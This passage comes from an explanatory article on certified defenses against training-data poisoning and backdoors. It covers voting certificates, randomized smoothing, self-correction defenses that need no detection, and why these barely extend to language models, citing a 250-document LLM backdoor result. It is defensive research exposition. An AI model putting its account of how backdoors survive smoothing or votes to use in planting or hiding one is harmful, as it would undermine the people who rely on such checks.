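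The two frameworks share much of their mathematics. A privacy profile is made up of certain f-divergences, and Rose and Oprea derive the formula for DPA with input noise as a special case of their own. Their framework can specify more finely how the attacker may change each example, while Saxena and colleagues can use many existing analyses of private training methods.

### What the developer has to control

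All these certificates assume the defender controls the training. The carmaker must split the data, add the noise and train the models itself, or trust whoever does. A dishonest trainer could skip the noise or put the same backdoor in every model, and the votes would look just as convincing.

They also assume a limit on what the attacker changed, which the defender usually cannot measure. A carmaker that collects photographs from the web doesn't know whether an attacker planted five of them or 5,000. The certificate gives only the number of poisoned photographs that the prediction can withstand. It is more useful if the carmaker has another way to limit how many photographs could be poisoned. For example, if the only doubtful supplier provided 200 of the photographs, the carmaker can check which predictions would stay the same whatever those 200 contain.

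Someone who buys a trained classifier from an untrusted supplier cannot use any of these training methods, but can still use randomized smoothing, which takes the most common label over many noisy copies of each photograph. Randomized smoothing guarantees only that the label stays the same for similar inputs, but this guarantee holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor.

Suppose the noise has a strength of 0.5, and 95 per cent of the noisy copies of a clean stop sign photograph get the label "stop", with the rest labelled "speed limit". The formula for R gives 0.82, so no trigger smaller than that can change the photograph's smoothed label, regardless of who trained the model. A sticker is a much larger change. If it still triggers the backdoor when noise is added, most noisy copies of the stickered sign get the label "speed limit", and smoothing certifies that wrong label in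 the same way.

The buyer can't tell the two cases apart from the certificates, because the car's camera captures only the sign with the sticker. More noise would protect against larger triggers, but an ordinary classifier may then fail to recognise the signs. The supplier has also decided how the model behaves on noisy pictures. Smoothing can therefore disable a faint or fragile backdoor, but it gives no general protection against a supplier who is free to choose the trigger.

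### Correcting a model without finding the backdoor

A buyer who knows something about the mathematical structure of the task may be able to do more. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) develops defenses that use this knowledge. They can work even on backdoors that no efficient detector can find, because they don't require the defender to find the backdoor.

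The idea comes from self-correction, an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers between 0 and 99 and returns the last two digits of the sum, but a backdoor makes it return 12 instead of 95 for 37 and 58. A user who wants the right answer can avoid asking about 37 and 58 directly.

The user picks two random numbers, say 81 and 26, and adds one to each input. The user keeps only the last two digits of each result, 18 and 84, and the program returns 02 for their sum. The user then asks for the sum of 81 and 26, and the program returns 07. The user subtracts the second answer from the first to get −5, then adds 100 to get 95.

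Each question on its own is a completely random pair of numbers, whatever the user wanted to know. If the program is wrong for at most 1 per cent of all pairs, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2 per cent. The user can repeat the procedure with fresh random numbers and take the most common result. After 11 repetitions, the chance that most results are wrong is less than one in 30 million.

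This works because of a property of addition. The user has to know only that the program is right for most inputs, and needs no information about its code or its backdoor. Even an attacker who chooses exactly which sums to corrupt cannot predict which ones the user will ask for.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this approach to machine-learning models in two ways. Global mitigation produces a new, backdoor-free model that the buyer can use for every input. Local mitigation corrects the answer for one input at a time, as in the addition example, and takes less computation. Both need only black-box access.

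They prove that global mitigation works if the correct labels are close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function. Suppose each input is a list of bits and each label is 1 or −1. Any such labelling is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which records whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. A Fourier-heavy function is, roughly, one in which a few patterns with large weights largely determine the labels. The defender finds the large weights by querying the suspect model and builds a new model from them. A backdoor that changes the labels of a share ε of all inputs can shift each weight by at most 2ε, so it cannot erase a weight much larger than that or create a false one.

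Local mitigation works for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input. If a function f is linear, for instance, then for any shift r

f(x) = 2f(x + r) − f(x + 2r)

so the defender can calculate the answer for x from the model's answers at two other points. With polynomials, this takes more points. The defender chooses the shift at random and combines many such estimates in a way that a few very wrong ones cannot distort.

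This is harder with real numbers than in the addition example. Real numbers do not wrap round at 100, so a shifted input may be unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model may answer it poorly. Small errors also add up. If a model is usually off by 1, the formula above can be off by 3, and the corresponding formula for a polynomial of degree five can be off by 63.

The main obstacle is that few practical tasks are known to have such a structure. A bank might have reason to think that a credit score should be roughly a weighted sum of an applicant's details. It could then correct each of a suspect model's scores with a few queries, although with enough trustworthy data it could estimate the weights itself. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a photograph shows a stop sign, so the proofs do not cover the sign classifier or most other neural networks that people buy.

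### Language models

So far, these guarantees barely extend to large language models. Both 2026 frameworks were tested only on small images. Saxena and colleagues mention one certified method for language tasks, *CROWD* (2024), but it is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Voting is easy with a fixed list, but if 50 chatbots each write a different paragraph, there may be no majority. Developers could still take votes on narrow decisions, such as whether to allow a payment.

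In Souly and colleagues' tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor. To certify an answer against that many, DPA needs the answer to lead by at least 500 votes, or 501 if it would lose a tie. The developer would also need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed.

The largest model in those tests was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data into 500 parts would leave each model 520 million tokens, enough for 26 million parameters at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The original model had 13 billion parameters. The certificate would then protect the answers of models far too small to be useful as chatbots.

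Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start, because the datasets are smaller and it is practical to train several versions of a model. A developer could split the fine-tuning examples into parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote on whether to carry out a request. But as with the picture classifiers that started from an ImageNet network, the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from the first stage of training would be in every version, and all of them could vote for the attacker's answer.
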